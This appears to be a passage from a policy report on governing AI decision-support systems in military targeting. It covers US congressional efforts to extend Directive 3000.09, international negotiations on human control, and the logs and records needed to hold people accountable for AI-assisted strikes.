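Lawmakers have tried to influence the new version of the directive. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense act would extend it to AI systems that support or materially influence decisions to use force, including target development and the choice of weapons, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender supported oversight but warned that the restrictions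 would be hard to loosen quickly enough as the software improved.

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that, in the Senate, Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. "Ultimate" responsibility would not help much in the hay truck case, because everyone already agrees that the commander gave the final approval. The House draft would affect more of the process because it also covers the recommendation.

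### Where international talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons in a UN expert group in Geneva since it was set up in 2016. As of mid-2025, no international forum was dedicated to decision-support systems, according to Blanchard and Bruun.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers AI recommendations in targeting and fire support. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, keep documentation that auditors can examine, and train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias. The declaration isn't binding and has no inspectors, so a reviewer can use it as a list of questions but can't enforce it.

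Many governments and campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control". Forty-two states supported it in a joint statement to the expert group in September 2025, according to The Cove. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain's defense ministry combines meaningful control with "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Cove describes these as related formulas based on the same law.

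Whether anyone could fail a standard for human control matters more than how it is worded. Human Rights Watch comes closest to a measurable standard in saying that control must extend to speed and scale and stay within users' cognitive capacities. A force could apply this by capping the recommendations each reviewer handles per hour and measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch at that rate.

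Human Rights Watch prepared these demands for the June 2026 exchanges on military AI in Geneva, which the UN General Assembly had called for. Besides proposing a moratorium, it asked states to disclose how they use AI in applying force, agree on practices for testing and legal review, and give victims a way to obtain redress. The exchanges were informal, so they could not bind any state.

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. For decision support systems, it has stressed legal review. Blanchard and Bruun report that it has also warned that the systems may undermine the human judgments the law requires.

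Russia and the United States have long argued that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in December 2024. In February 2026, Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain had endorsed a nonbinding declaration, and that the United States and China had not.

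Opponents of new rules are right that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply whatever software a force uses. New rules could also burden the states that obey them while others continue as before. But the existing duties don't specify how long a force must keep its logs or when a software update requires another review. An agreement on these procedures could be useful even between governments that reject a ban.

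Blanchard and Bruun, writing for SIPRI, set out three ways to proceed:

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons | Builds on a decade of expertise | Those talks avoid focusing on AI as such, and the wider subject could overwhelm them |
| Start a separate process | Can deal with data, surveillance and human rights | Takes time and money, and could produce conflicting rules |
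| Take no specific approach and rely on broader talks about military AI | Flexible | Likely to produce only general principles |

They recommend that states consider a separate process but don't insist on one. Conflicting rules would be dangerous because changing a setting can turn an advisory system into an autonomous one. A separate process could reduce that danger by using the same definitions and applying the stricter rules wherever a person only confirms the system's recommendation.

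### The records that accountability needs

Each kind of record helps to prove something different about the strike on the hay truck.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The inputs, with their sources and dates | Whether current information was available |
| The model version, settings and threshold | Who approved that configuration, and whether investigators can reproduce the error |
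| The recommendation as the reviewer saw it, with scores and warnings | What a reasonable commander could have believed |
| The evidence each reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the reviewer made the feasible checks |
| Each reviewer's name, decision and reasons | Knowledge, intent or carelessness |

Reasons are the easiest of these to leave out. An entry such as "launch rails visible at 14:06, confirmed by observer" gives an investigator two facts to check, whereas a box marked "reviewed" doesn't show why the analyst thought the truck carried rockets. The Cove suggests a spoken procedure for the board that approves targets. The operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and any doubts about the data, and the commander acknowledges each one aloud before deciding. A recording would preserve much of the evidence without typing. For urgent cases, The Cove proposes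 a shorter version, a checklist of the same four items for the commander to sign. The first question it suggests for the legal officer is whether the target is lawful based on evidence independent of the AI.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want forces to preserve models' written reasoning. This reasoning can help investigators find which documents a model used, but it doesn't prove why the model gave its answer. Contracts should also let the force keep or rerun old versions of a model, since part of the evidence could otherwise be lost when the supplier retires it.

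Investigators in the chain of command can demand these records, but they may work for the officers whose decisions they examine. An inspector general is more independent. Courts-martial can order people to produce evidence, but victims who sue or file information requests will usually face secrecy rules. The ICC can ask a state for records, but the state can object on national security grounds.

Congress can demand more information than most outsiders because its committees can issue subpoenas. The Pentagon must also notify the defense committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09 and include an unclassified explanation. That requirement doesn't cover a target-nomination program outside the directive, because using one requires no waiver. One of the bills for the 2027 defense act would require reports to Congress on incidents and details of tests, according to NOTUS's *The U.S.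 Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, though it leaves "human judgment" undefined.

Individual lawmakers can question the Pentagon but usually can't compel an answer. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the directive so quickly. In the letter, Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to analyzing and reducing civilian harm. An overseer could also request the complete record of one randomly chosen strike, to check whether the logs exist before anyone needs them for an inquiry.

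The force also has to keep the logs long enough for people outside the military to ask about them. Maven's part in the 2019 attack near Barisha became public more than six years later, so logs kept for only five years would already have been deleted.
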